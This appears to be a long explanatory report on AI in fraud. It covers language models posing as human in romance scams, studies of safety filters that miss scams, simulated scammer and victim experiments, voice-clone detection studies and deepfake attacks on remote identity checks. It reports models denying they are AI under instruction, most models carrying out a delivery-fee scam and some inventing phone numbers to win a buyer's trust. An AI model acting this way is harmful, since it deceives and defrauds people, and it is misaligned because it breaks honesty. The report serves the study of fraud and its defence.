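Some participants in the WhatsApp study briefly doubted that the AI was a person, usually because it seemed to know so much. It also made obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name. Simple excuses were enough to convince nearly all the doubters that their partner was human. One participant asked the partner whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed his explanation.

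When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, as people reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. But guessing would almost never produce that result, so the conversations must have contained real clues. Participants could use those clues once they knew that exactly one partner was an AI and could compare the two, but the target of a romance scam has neither advantage.

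Asking directly whether the other party is an AI is not much help either. The team put five plain questions about this to GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, which were all instructed to pose as human. They asked each model every question 20 times, and none of the 300 answers contained an admission of being an AI.

This result depends heavily on the instructions. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, placed 17 text models in roles such as customer service agent or companion, without telling them whether to reveal what they were. When asked directly, they disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models disclosed being AI in over 99% of answers without a professional role and in 36.2% with one.

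*RealityTest* then took the models that most often disclosed they were AI and added a single instruction to hide their identity. Their disclosure rates fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed almost 90% of the time when given no role, but less than 5% of the time with the instruction. Because a scammer chooses the instructions, a denial is very little evidence that the victim is talking to a person, though an admission is still informative.

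Many people would not ask directly whether they were talking to a machine. The benchmark's researchers described ambiguous conversations to 784 people in 49 countries and asked what they would say next to find out. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions. The share was lower in dating scenarios, probably because the question would insult a real match. In those scenarios, people more often proposed a test of what the partner could do. A video call is an obvious test, but workers in the scam companies that Gressel and colleagues studied already had software for faking one.

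### Why filters that read single messages miss the scam

The company supplying the AI might detect a scam that the target does not notice. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that developers can use to screen messages: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They could not ethically send victims' real chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-scam conversations, each covering seven days of the hook and line stages. Experts on these scams reviewed 40% of them. The model also wrote 250 conversations each for tax scams, marketplace scams and ordinary chats.

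The filters judged every message separately. A conversation counted as flagged if any message in it set off an alarm.

| Conversations | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Marketplace scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance scams | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The paper nevertheless reports a detection rate of zero for the romance scams, because the researchers read the flagged conversations and judged every flag to be a mistake. For example, OpenAI's filter had classed some friendly teasing as harassment.

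A tax scam uses threats and urgent demands, so a single message can give it away. In the first two stages of a romance scam, the messages contain questions about the target's day, sympathy and talk about the future, just as messages between honest couples do. The offence consists of the whole conversation, in which someone with a false identity builds intimacy quickly, finds out what the target owns and then turns to investments. A filter that checks one message at a time cannot detect this pattern. The model's supplier may never see the demand for money, because the scam's senior staff take over for that part. OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly check for abusive language, which explains why they missed the cruder scams too.

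OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance scam conversations, 47 times the rate for ordinary chats, but this may reflect the conversations' length rather than any ability to recognise a scam. Each romance conversation ran to between 210 and 350 messages. A filter that misfired at random on one message in every 1,000 to 1,700 would flag about 18.8% of them. Gressel and colleagues do not report the length of the ordinary chats, so this explanation cannot be ruled out. The flags could still count as detection, because all of those conversations were scams and an alarm can protect someone even if the filter raised it for the wrong reason.

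The friendly messages give a filter just as little to flag when a person writes them, and scammers were already moving their targets to encrypted apps to escape the dating sites' own checks. With AI, however, a worker who pastes a chat into ChatGPT lets a company see a conversation it previously could not. That company could also help protect the target, though filters like these would not achieve that.

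### Following the whole conversation

Gressel and colleagues suggest analysing how a conversation develops over time. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) show that current models are far from doing this well. They used language models to reconstruct 11,573 scam conversations from reports that people filed with the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation. The conversations covered 20 kinds of scam, including romance and investment fraud. Models then estimated, turn by turn, whether the scammer was about to reach the final stage, such as asking for payment.

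The best system was BERT, a small language model that the team trained for the task. When shown one turn from just before the final stage and one from earlier, it gave the later turn the higher risk score 83% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a simple rule based on how many turns had passed was right 78% of the time. Four general-purpose language models without special training were right only 63% to 70% of the time.

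The systems also gave little early warning. With the threshold set to allow a 10% false alarm rate, they raised their first alert an average of 1.3 to 2.0 turns before the final stage. That may be early enough to interrupt a payment, but most of the trust-building has already happened by then. If the same rate applied to every message in a week-long romance, it would produce dozens of false alarms.

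Every conversation in the dataset was a scam, so the test measures whether a model can detect when a scam is about to end. A dating site has a different task, distinguishing scams from honest courtship, and the low base rate of scams makes that harder. A bank's hold or warning comes later, when there is at least a payment to examine.

### Scams with an AI on both sides

Researchers can run thousands of scam conversations safely if a model also plays the victim. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) used this method to study a common marketplace fraud in which a seller offers a free item, collects a delivery fee and never delivers. Ten models played the seller, and each also played four types of buyer, ranging from trusting to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%).

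Eight of the ten models went along with the scam almost every time. xAI's Grok 4.7 always refused, and Meta's Muse Spark stopped selling and warned the buyer in 55 of its 120 conversations. Running both sides of the conversation cost about 2.5 cents per payment, and the fee was $35 or $70. This is strong evidence that a model can cheaply take over the talking in a small fraud. But the typical successful conversation lasted only three turns, so this figure is a poor guide to the cost of a courtship lasting months.

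The study also suggests what kind of caution helps. When the seller went along with the scam, three of the four buyer types paid 87% to 92% of the time, including one that disliked paying in advance but accepted reassurances such as paying only half up front. The guarded buyer, who wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found again, paid only 21% of the time.

Some models persuaded even the guarded buyer to pay by inventing a name or telephone number. Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave this buyer a false number in 16 conversations and collected the fee in all of them. The experiment confined both sides to the chat, so the buyer could not call the number. A person could have called and might have discovered the lie, but even an answered call would not have been a separate-channel check, because the seller had supplied the number.

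The model playing the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages in 472 conversations, but still took the money in 133 of them. Other models protected the buyer without refusing. In 188 conversations, most of them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro, the seller agreed to payment on delivery and the buyer lost nothing. Squire detected these outcomes by recording what happened to the buyer's money. Evaluations that score how useful a model's answers are to a fraudster leave this out.

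Simulated victims did much better in a larger study. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, generated 18,648 dialogues in English and Chinese between eight models, covering ten kinds of fraud, including romance. The scammer succeeded in only 4.1% of the Chinese dialogues and 5.4% of the English ones. The victim explicitly identified a scam in 37.9% of the Chinese dialogues and 32.6% of the English ones. Another 29.6% of the Chinese dialogues and 41.3% of the English ones ended with neither outcome, and the rest broke off, mostly because of a model's safety rules.

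In the unresolved dialogues, the victims resisted to the end without detecting a scam. Across the dialogues, victims often asked for independent confirmation, took their time or declined to move to another channel. But Yuan and colleagues limited every dialogue to ten turns, and the unresolved ones averaged more than nine, so many of these victims were still talking when the experiment ended. A romance scammer would have had weeks to continue.

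The gap between Squire's 61% and these 4% to 5% probably reflects the victims' instructions more than the scammers' skill. Squire's buyers wanted the furniture and were ready to pay once the seller met certain conditions, while the victims in Yuan and colleagues' study were ordinary users in a potentially suspicious situation. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. When playing the victim in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the scam in 69.3% of its dialogues, while Meta's Llama 3.1 did so in 15.5%. Neither study included a human scammer or a human victim, so they cannot show whether people find an AI harder to refuse than a person.

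## Cloned voices: what listeners can and cannot tell

The romance scam experiments used only text. On the telephone the target also hears a voice, and people often treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, as the Fideuram chairman did. Most research on cloned voices uses listening experiments to measure whether people notice a clone, and fewer studies measure whether people comply with requests made in a cloned voice.

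### What a clone copies

People can identify an acquaintance on the phone by the sound of the voice, the caller's manner, shared knowledge, and the name or number on the screen. A clone copies the sound, but the manner depends on the technique. In text-to-speech, the offender types the words and software speaks them, often sounding like someone reading aloud. In voice conversion, the offender speaks and software changes the voice almost instantly, keeping the offender's own timing, emotion and hesitations. Some systems need only a few seconds of the real person's speech to clone a voice.

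Neither voice cloning nor faking the caller's number gives the offender the knowledge that the victim shares with the person being impersonated, so the offender has to research it or avoid needing it. Faking the number is much older than voice cloning. According to *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023), it has been possible since telephone companies introduced caller ID in 1987. Once the first network accepts a false number, later networks pass it on without checking.

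The caller name shown on a telephone can strongly affect whether people comply with a scam call. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) placed unannounced calls to 3,000 work telephones at Arizona State University. They played a recorded message, supposedly from the tax office or a payroll department, requesting the last four digits of the person's Social Security number. The calls varied across ten groups of 300 in features such as the accent, the story, and whether the voice was human or synthesised. Two groups heard the same payroll message, but one also saw the caller name "W-2 Administration", a plausible name that the university had added to its directory for the test. Significantly more people entered digits in the group that saw the false name.

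ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019) reports that, in a follow-up survey, people who had entered digits said the caller ID had helped convince them. Most respondents who had received the tax call already knew that the tax office does not make such calls, and some said a foreign accent had made them more suspicious. An offender can now use AI to remove the accent, but a perfect voice does not help against someone who knows that the real office would not call.

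### Clones compared with sound-alikes

A voice clone is most useful when the target knows the person being imitated. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, without telling them that some of the voices were artificial, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both.

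The median listener answered "same person" every time when both clips were real recordings of one person, 83% of the time when one clip was a clone, and 11% of the time when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. A listener relying on voice alone would therefore reject most human sound-alikes but accept most clones.

This is close to the comparison needed to measure uplift, because a gang without AI has to find a person who sounds right. It somewhat overstates AI's advantage, since the sound-alikes came from only 220 volunteers and were not trying to imitate anyone. A professional impersonator would do better, but perhaps still not as well as software. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people found fake political speeches harder to recognise when software had synthesised the voice than when a voice actor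 had performed it.

### Telling AI voices from real ones

In a different task, Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 listeners to label clips, played one at a time, as real or AI-generated. Half the clips were clones. The listeners labelled 60.8% of the clones and 32.6% of the real voices as AI-generated, so that label slightly less than doubles the odds that a voice is artificial.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners did considerably worse. The study used recordings of 40 people reading a sentence, clones of their voices, and 40 generic AI voices that copied nobody. One group of 50 listeners heard the real recordings mixed with the generic voices, and flagged 59% of the generic voices and 19% of the real ones as AI. A second group of 50 heard the same recordings mixed with the clones, and flagged 42% of the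 clones and 38% of the real voices.

The second group thus made twice as many false alarms about identical recordings. These listeners may simply have been more suspicious, or they may have been less able to hear a difference. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. It assumes that every voice gives the listener some impression of artificiality, and that the listener answers "AI" when the impression passes a personal threshold. The impressions from AI voices and from real voices form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their centres measures the ability to tell the voices apart:

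> d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at 0 and 84% at about 1. A more suspicious listener has a lower threshold, which raises both rates and leaves d′ unchanged. If d′ is 0, the listener is guessing.

For the first group, z(59%) is 0.23 and z(19%) is −0.88, so d′ is about 1.1. For the second group, z(42%) is −0.20 and z(38%) is −0.31, so d′ is about 0.1. Lavan and colleagues calculated d′ for each listener and then averaged the results, which gave 1.30 and 0.10.

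The second group had lost almost all ability to tell cloned voices from real ones. They caught 42% of the clones, but if they had only become more suspicious, their higher false alarm rate would have come with a detection rate of about 79%. Their extra suspicion hid part of the loss by raising the number of clones they caught; at the first group's false alarm rate of 19%, they would have caught only about 22%.

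A third group heard all 120 voices together. They flagged 61% of the generic AI voices, 30% of the clones and 28% of the real recordings. The detection rate for the same clones had fallen from 42% to 30%, probably because the more obviously artificial voices made the other voices sound more human.

Lavan and colleagues made their test hard by removing breaths and background noise from all the recordings, so even the real voices sounded unnaturally clean. Barrington and colleagues left such sounds in, which may be why their listeners could still tell some of the voices apart.

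### Sixteen scam calls

The voices in both experiments read neutral sentences or answered harmless questions. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 Americans judged the openings of scam calls instead. The team wrote four scripts, about a compromised bank account, a tax problem, a lottery win and a television prize. Two people and two generic AI voices each delivered two of the scripts, once calmly and once urgently, making 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds.

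Listeners classified 37.5% of the clips correctly, which the paper describes as worse than chance. But they could also answer "unsure", which the team counted as wrong, so 50% is the wrong baseline for guessing. The paper's figures for the most common answer to each clip imply that at most 73 of the 352 answers were "unsure". Between 38% and 47% of the definite answers were therefore correct, and 47% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

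Bhatti and colleagues report a d′ near zero but not the detection and false alarm rates used to calculate it. The answers for each clip imply that listeners called between about 26% and 44% of AI voices artificial (the detection rate), and between 40% and 49% of human voices artificial (the false alarm rate). Even in the best case, listeners were barely more likely to call an AI voice artificial than a human one.

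Only two people recorded the human clips, and they read "uh" and "um" from a script. Such lines may sound unnatural whoever reads them, which could explain some of the false alarms. The AI voices were not clones, so the experiment did not test impersonation of a particular person. It suggests that an offender posing as an unknown bank employee can use an off-the-shelf voice with little risk that its sound will reveal the call as fake.

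Listeners mostly said they took pauses, filler words, breathing and emotion as signs of a human voice, and smooth or monotonous delivery as a sign of an artificial one. The scripts for human and artificial clips contained the same hesitations, so these cues did not distinguish them. The nine of 22 listeners who had taken security awareness training misjudged an average of 9.6 of 16 clips, compared with 10 for the whole group.

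### Growing suspicion of real voices

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgements about real recordings and the output of 138 speech systems. In a similar game in 2021, players caught 72.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 27.3% of the real voices. In the newer game, players caught 71.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 35.9% of the real voices.

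Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse than before at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech and have mainly grown more distrustful of real speech. Their figures suggest that both ability and trust fell. The rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 1.21 in 2021 and 0.92 in 2026. If players had kept their earlier sensitivity while growing equally suspicious, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes instead of 71%. That 71% average includes many older systems, and players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are among the easiest for an offender to use. Some of the change may come from the real recordings, because the later game drew on collections that did not exist in 2021.

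Suspicion was even higher among the 4,100 American adults in *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* (2026). Most of them heard or read one scam message and answered questions about it. They called 70.3% of the AI voices artificial, but they also called between 54.2% and 75.7% of the human voices artificial, depending on the scenario, so the first figure alone overstates how well they could tell the two apart.

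The table summarizes the experiments. The last column shows how much a listener's answer of "AI" multiplies the odds that the voice really is AI.

| Experiment | AI voices called AI | Real voices called AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 60.8% | 32.6% | 1.9 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | 59% | 19% | 3.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 42% | 38% | 1.1 |
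| Bhatti and colleagues, scam calls with generic voices | 26–44% | 40–49% | at most 1.1 |
| Online game, 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 2.7 |
| Online game, 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 2.0 |
| Survey of 4,100 adults, scam messages | 70.3% | 54–76% | 0.9–1.3 |

Practice may help a little. Players in the 2026 game got 67% of their first five clips right, and those who stayed for more than 15 rounds reached 71%, but they learned the correct answer after each clip, which doesn't happen on a real phone call. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech without improving their judgements. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 listeners did worse than chance at marking fully synthetic speech, yet they rated real and synthetic speech differently on qualities such as how mechanical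 the voice sounded. People seem to perceive differences that they can't use to identify synthetic speech. Detection software can pick up some of what they miss.

### From headphones to a real call

A real call is harder for the listener than any of these tests in several respects. The participants knew they were judging voices, whereas the target of a scam is thinking about a kidnapped daughter or an urgent payment. In most of the experiments, participants also knew that some voices were artificial. Players of the online game could replay a clip as often as they liked.

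Clones are also far rarer on the telephone than in a laboratory, and nobody can treat a third of calls from friends and family as suspect. If a listener with the average ability in Barrington and colleagues' experiment doubted only 1% of genuine calls, they would catch about 5% of clones instead of 61%. This estimate assumes that the bell-curve model holds at that extreme.

A bad phone line hides flaws in a cloned voice, and the offender can blame the line for anything that still sounds odd. The bad line may not make the message much harder to follow. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* describes an experiment in which people listening through background noise understood 54.1% of what real speakers said and about 67.5% of what clones of their voices said.

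But a call gives the target more to judge than a five-second clip does. In Barrington and colleagues' main experiment, listeners were more accurate when clips were longer or speech was spontaneous. In an earlier version of the paper, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) describe a follow-up with only 30 listeners, whose median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for unscripted speech. The difference was not statistically significant, but the team cautiously suggests asking a caller open-ended questions to keep the conversation going.

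This advice is weaker than it looks. In the main experiment, the six clips that every listener classified correctly were all recordings of real people, with mouth clicks, hesitations and background noise. Longer speech may therefore reassure people about honest callers more than it exposes clones. An offender who uses voice conversion also produces genuine hesitations. Questions are more useful as a test of what the caller knows, because cloning a person's voice does not copy their memory. However, the offender may have researched the answers, and a frightened target may not think to ask.

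Familiarity with the voice should help too. The listeners in the main experiments had never met the speakers, whereas people know the voices of partners and close friends very well. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Listeners who knew a voice tended to rate its clone as less trustworthy than the recording, or about equally trustworthy, while strangers tended to rate the clone higher. Acquaintances therefore hear something different, but the ratings do not measure whether they would have recognised a fake. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes a less encouraging experiment, in which participants heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and judged it correctly in only 37% of cases. That figure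 covers only judgements of the clone, so it may reflect trust in a known voice as much as the quality of the copy.

### Calls that ask for something

Hardly anyone has tested cloned voices of familiar people in actual calls. The closest attempt is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), in which seven pairs of relatives or friends took part in simulated scam calls. One member of each pair received a call in the other's cloned voice from what looked like a trusted number. Recipients found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive. Participants in both roles saw no immediate defence other than agreeing on a secret word in advance. The study cannot show how much the clone contributed, because it had only 14 participants and no comparison calls in an unfamiliar voice or from an unknown number.

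Machines can also hold the conversation. Bhatti and colleagues mention ViKing, a 2025 system that connects a language model and synthetic speech to the telephone network. In controlled experiments, it got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates, but the experiments did not examine how authentic the voice seemed.

The survey of 4,100 adults did cover compliance, although it used recordings and transcripts instead of live calls. Across five AI-voiced scams, 16.5% of participants said they would or might do what the caller wanted. The most successful scam, at 36.1%, used a cloned voice of a sister in distress. The voice could hardly have been that of each participant's own sister, so the figure leaves out the effect of recognising a loved one. It also reflects the story and not only the voice, since a human voice asking for a donation reached 32.6%.

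The best predictor of compliance in the survey was how persuasive people found the caller, whether they thought the voice was human or AI. So a listener can notice that a voice is artificial and still comply, perhaps because banks and other companies also use automated voices.

The survey's clearest evidence of uplift concerns attacker effort. Calls made by a scammer on American wages would lose an estimated $27 an hour, while calls made with the best AI voices would earn $1 to $3 an hour. At that rate, an offender would need 226 to 655 days of continuous calling to recover the cost of building the system. Human scammers on much lower wages may already be cheaper than AI, as they were in the compounds in Southeast Asia.

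### Impersonated officials and relatives

AI was undoubtedly used in a case from January 2024, when an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a recorded call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that the political consultant Steven Kramer was behind the call, and that a magician, Paul Carpenter, made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs' software, which cost as little as $5 a month. The authorities fined Kramer $6 million and the telephone company that transmitted the calls $1 million.

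The clone saved effort, but a good impressionist could have recorded the same 40 seconds, and many people can imitate a president. The clone also did not hide the people responsible. Because the call was a recording, voters could not ask a question that might have exposed it as fake.

Relatives' voices are a different matter, because professional impressionists don't imitate ordinary people. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) describes a call to Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian, from a man who said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He played a short recording of the daughter's panicked voice, then did the rest of the talking himself. Del Mastro wired $5,400 and realised it was a scam only when her daughter didn't appear at the agreed pick-up spot. She then rang her daughter, who was at work.

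The caller needed the voice for only a few seconds, so he avoided the long, spontaneous conversation in which a clone might be easiest to notice. Del Mastro discovered the fraud through her daughter's absence, and Fideuram discovered the fraud in its case through irregularities in the transfers. The sound of the voice did not expose the offender in either case. Del Mastro confirmed the fraud by calling a known number, which works equally well against a clone and an actress.

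Investigators often struggle to establish afterwards that a caller used AI. Nautilus presents the Del Mastro call as voice cloning, but one woman can also pass for another without AI, most easily in a few seconds of screaming or sobbing. In the Fideuram case, the claim that the caller used AI rests on two unnamed sources. Unless someone recorded the call, investigators have no audio to analyse and must rely on the victim's memory. That memory seems to be weak evidence of AI, because in the survey of 4,100 adults, more than half of those who heard a human scammer thought the voice was artificial.

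## Remote identity checks: forged documents, faces and job applicants

Banks, government agencies and employers often check people's identity without meeting them. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software checks whether both are genuine and show the same person. An institution can run the same test on every applicant, keep the images and examine them again months later, whereas someone who answers a scam call has to judge the caller within minutes.

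When a bank's identity check fails, the main effect is that stolen money becomes harder to trace to a person. The money has to go to an account, and if that account is in a false name, investigators cannot use the name to find the holder.

### What each step can establish

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides a remote check into document validation, face matching and a test of whether a live person is in front of the camera. Some apps also read the chip in a passport or identity card, and institutions can compare the applicant's details with other records.

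| Step | What the software does | Effect of synthetic media |
|---|---|---|
| Read the document | Looks for signs of forgery in a photo of the card | Weaker, because AI can alter or invent the photo |
| Read the chip | Checks the issuer's digital signature on the data and portrait | None, because a generated image has no valid signature |
| Match the face | Compares the selfie with the portrait | Weaker if the offender controls both pictures |
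| Test for a live person | Looks for printouts, screens and masks, or asks the user to blink or turn | Weaker, because software can animate a false face |
| Compare records | Checks names, addresses and devices against other data | Little, though stolen details of a real person may pass |

An offender can pass a bank's face-matching check by putting the same invented face on the card and in the selfie, because the software correctly finds that the two match. The chip prevents this because its signed portrait shows the document's real owner. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes how an app can verify that portrait cryptographically. An offender with a stolen passport would then have to imitate the owner's face well enough to pass the live test.

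Without AI, an offender could look for someone who resembles the owner. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 16 face-matching products against such impostors. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, the median product wrongly accepted impostors of similar demographics 11 times as often as random ones. But the better products still accepted very few. One vendor, Shufti, reports 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 0.02%. A copy of the owner's face could therefore help an offender considerably more than a similar-looking stranger would, if it passes the check for a live person.

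### Forgeries that need no AI

DHS also tested document checks, and the results were poor. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that, of seven products, five accepted too many fake cards and four rejected too many genuine ones. One product rejected more than 97% of the genuine cards but accepted more than 10% of the fakes, so it was more likely to reject a genuine card than a fake one. Microblink probably had the best result. It says its product accepted 0.88% of the fakes and rejected 3.15% of the genuine cards.

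A DHS investigations laboratory helped supply the fakes, and Biometric Update does not mention AI being used to make them. If many products already accept ordinary forgeries, AI may add little to an offender's chance of passing this step, even if it makes the forgery much cheaper.

Products that check whether a user is a live person had mixed results in DHS tests. DHS tested 12 passive products, which examine a picture or video after the user has taken it, and six active ones, which ask the user to do something. Only one passive product stayed within the DHS limit for missed attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That product missed 1.7% of attacks and flagged fewer than 0.5% of honest users. One active product stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of honest users.

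These tests used presentation attacks, in which the offender puts something such as a mask, a printout or a screen in front of the camera. An offender can also replace the camera's feed. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warns of webcam software that plays a prepared video in place of live pictures. A product that recognises every mask may still miss a replaced feed, so the DHS results are weak evidence of how well products resist injected deepfakes.

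Lighting can cause remote identity checks to flag honest users. Howard and colleagues tested nine passive products on pictures of 634 volunteers. The vendors had set their products to flag about 1% of honest users. In office light, seven products flagged fewer than 3% of volunteers on each of the three phones tested. Four did so when an app took the pictures automatically, and only one did in near darkness. One product flagged nobody in office light but flagged 66% of people photographed with an iPhone in the dark.

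False alarms also add up across the steps. If three steps each wrongly reject 5% of honest applicants, independently of one another, about 14% fail at least one. In an earlier round, DHS tried more than 3,000 combinations of products, and only 5% of them verified at least 90% of legitimate users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

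### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

An institution can add software that looks for traces of AI generation in the images. Researchers usually evaluate these detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake image receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

Detectors often had an AUC close to 1 on laboratory collections, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on images, video and audio that people had found online in 2024 and suspected of being fake. The AUC of freely available detectors fell by 45% for images, 48% for audio and 50% for video. One video detector dropped from 0.96 to 0.63. The best commercial products did better, with 82% accuracy on images, 78% on video and 89% on audio.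 The audio figure may be too high, because the team sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake.

The collection was harder to classify than ordinary media because it consisted of doubtful cases. But much of the drop in accuracy came from outdated training data. When the researchers retrained the free detectors on part of the new material, the best video detector reached 75% accuracy on the rest, close to the commercial products.

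Newer tests show progress on images and much less on video. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, collected 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents, most of them fake. The best commercial image detector, Reality Defender, was right 93.5% of the time, while always answering "fake" would have been right 86% of the time. On video, all three commercial products scored below the 82% that always answering "fake" would have achieved.

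Hive's video detector flagged too few videos at its standard setting. The published figures imply that it missed 93 of 141 fakes and wrongly flagged only three of 32 genuine videos. AI or Not missed only 24 fakes but flagged 19 of the genuine videos, so its flags were weak evidence that a video was fake.

In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 difficult images and found the same problem with standard settings. Some detectors were good at scoring fakes higher than genuine images, but their threshold for calling an image fake was in the wrong place. A bank can adjust the threshold if it has enough confirmed fakes and genuine images to calibrate the product, but an ordinary user can't.

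*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) describes a detector that BitMind keeps retraining on fakes made to fool it. In BitMind's own tests on the 2024 collection, the detector reached an AUC of 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video, slightly above the best commercial results from December 2024. But with the false alarm rate set to 1%, it caught only 24% of the fake videos. This is the most useful recent figure for a bank, and a vendor has little reason to understate its own product's performance.

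Retraining helped with unfamiliar fakes. Successive versions raised the AUC from 0.864 to 0.936 on video from generators that were not in an older version's training data. A bank that buys a detector and never updates it should therefore expect it to perform worse as offenders change their tools.

None of these collections consists of selfies from identity checks. A bank controls how its customers take pictures, which should make forgeries easier to detect than in compressed clips from social media. But an offender can tailor a forgery to a particular check and try again if it fails.

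### Twenty-two wrong flags for each forgery caught

*DF26* (2026), a benchmark built from current video generators, has 2,420 generated videos and 271 real ones. Forgeries make up a far smaller share of the applications a bank receives. Suppose 1 applicant in 1,000 submits a forgery, and a detector catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of honest applicants. Among 100,000 applicants, it would flag 90 of the 100 forgers and 1,998 of the 99,900 honest people, or about 22 honest people for each forger.

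In general, at this base rate:

> wrong flags per forgery caught = 999 × false alarm rate ÷ detection rate

The table applies this formula to measured error rates, but the base rate is assumed. The two results from Lin and colleagues are based on only 32 genuine items each.

| Check | Forgeries flagged | Genuine items flagged | Wrong flags per forgery caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 2% | 22 |
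| One document check in the DHS test (Biometric Update) | 86.2% | 0.6% | 7 |
| Microblink's document check (Microblink) | 99.1% | 3.15% | 32 |
| Best commercial image detector (Chandra and colleagues) | 71% | about 1.2% | about 17 |
| Reality Defender, images (Lin and colleagues) | 94.5% | 12.5% | about 130 |
| AI or Not, video (Lin and colleagues) | 83% | 59% | about 700 |
| BitMind, video (Miyachi and Uys) | 24% | 1% | 42 |

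In Chandra and colleagues' collection, 99% of the images flagged by the best commercial detector were fake. If only 1 image in 1,000 were fake, that share would fall to between 4% and 11%.

For every 100,000 applicants, Microblink's product would catch about 13 more forgeries than the other document check, but it would also flag about 2,550 more honest people, or almost 200 for each extra forgery caught. This could be worthwhile for a bank that can resolve a flag by asking for a second photo, but it wouldn't be worthwhile if a flag meant that someone lost access to unemployment benefits.

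*AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) assumes 15 minutes per alert at an illustrative regional bank. At that pace, staff would need 522 hours to deal with the 2,088 flags in the invented example, or almost six hours for each forgery caught.

A second check of the flagged applicants can shorten the list. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, 81 forgers and only 40 honest people remain, but it misses nine more forgeries. Two detectors trained on similar images will tend to make the same mistakes, however. Jagtiani and colleagues also see this danger in fraud systems that learn from the same past data. Checking where the applicant's phone is, or which other accounts use it, is more likely to provide independent evidence.

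### Bank accounts in invented names

FinCEN said in a November 2024 alert that banks had been reporting suspected deepfakes more often since 2023. Offenders had used AI to alter or generate pictures of driving licences and passports, sometimes combining them with stolen personal details. Some had opened accounts this way and used them to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds.

According to FinCEN, banks often discovered the false documents when they re-reviewed the papers used to open an account. Even if the customer's portrait had no visible flaw, a reverse image search could show that it came from an online gallery of AI-generated faces.

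Other discoveries began when the account's behaviour prompted staff to look more closely at the documents. The customer logged in from an unexpected location, several similar accounts seemed to act together, or a new account moved money out as soon as it arrived. Some offenders also tried to avoid live checks by claiming repeated technical problems.

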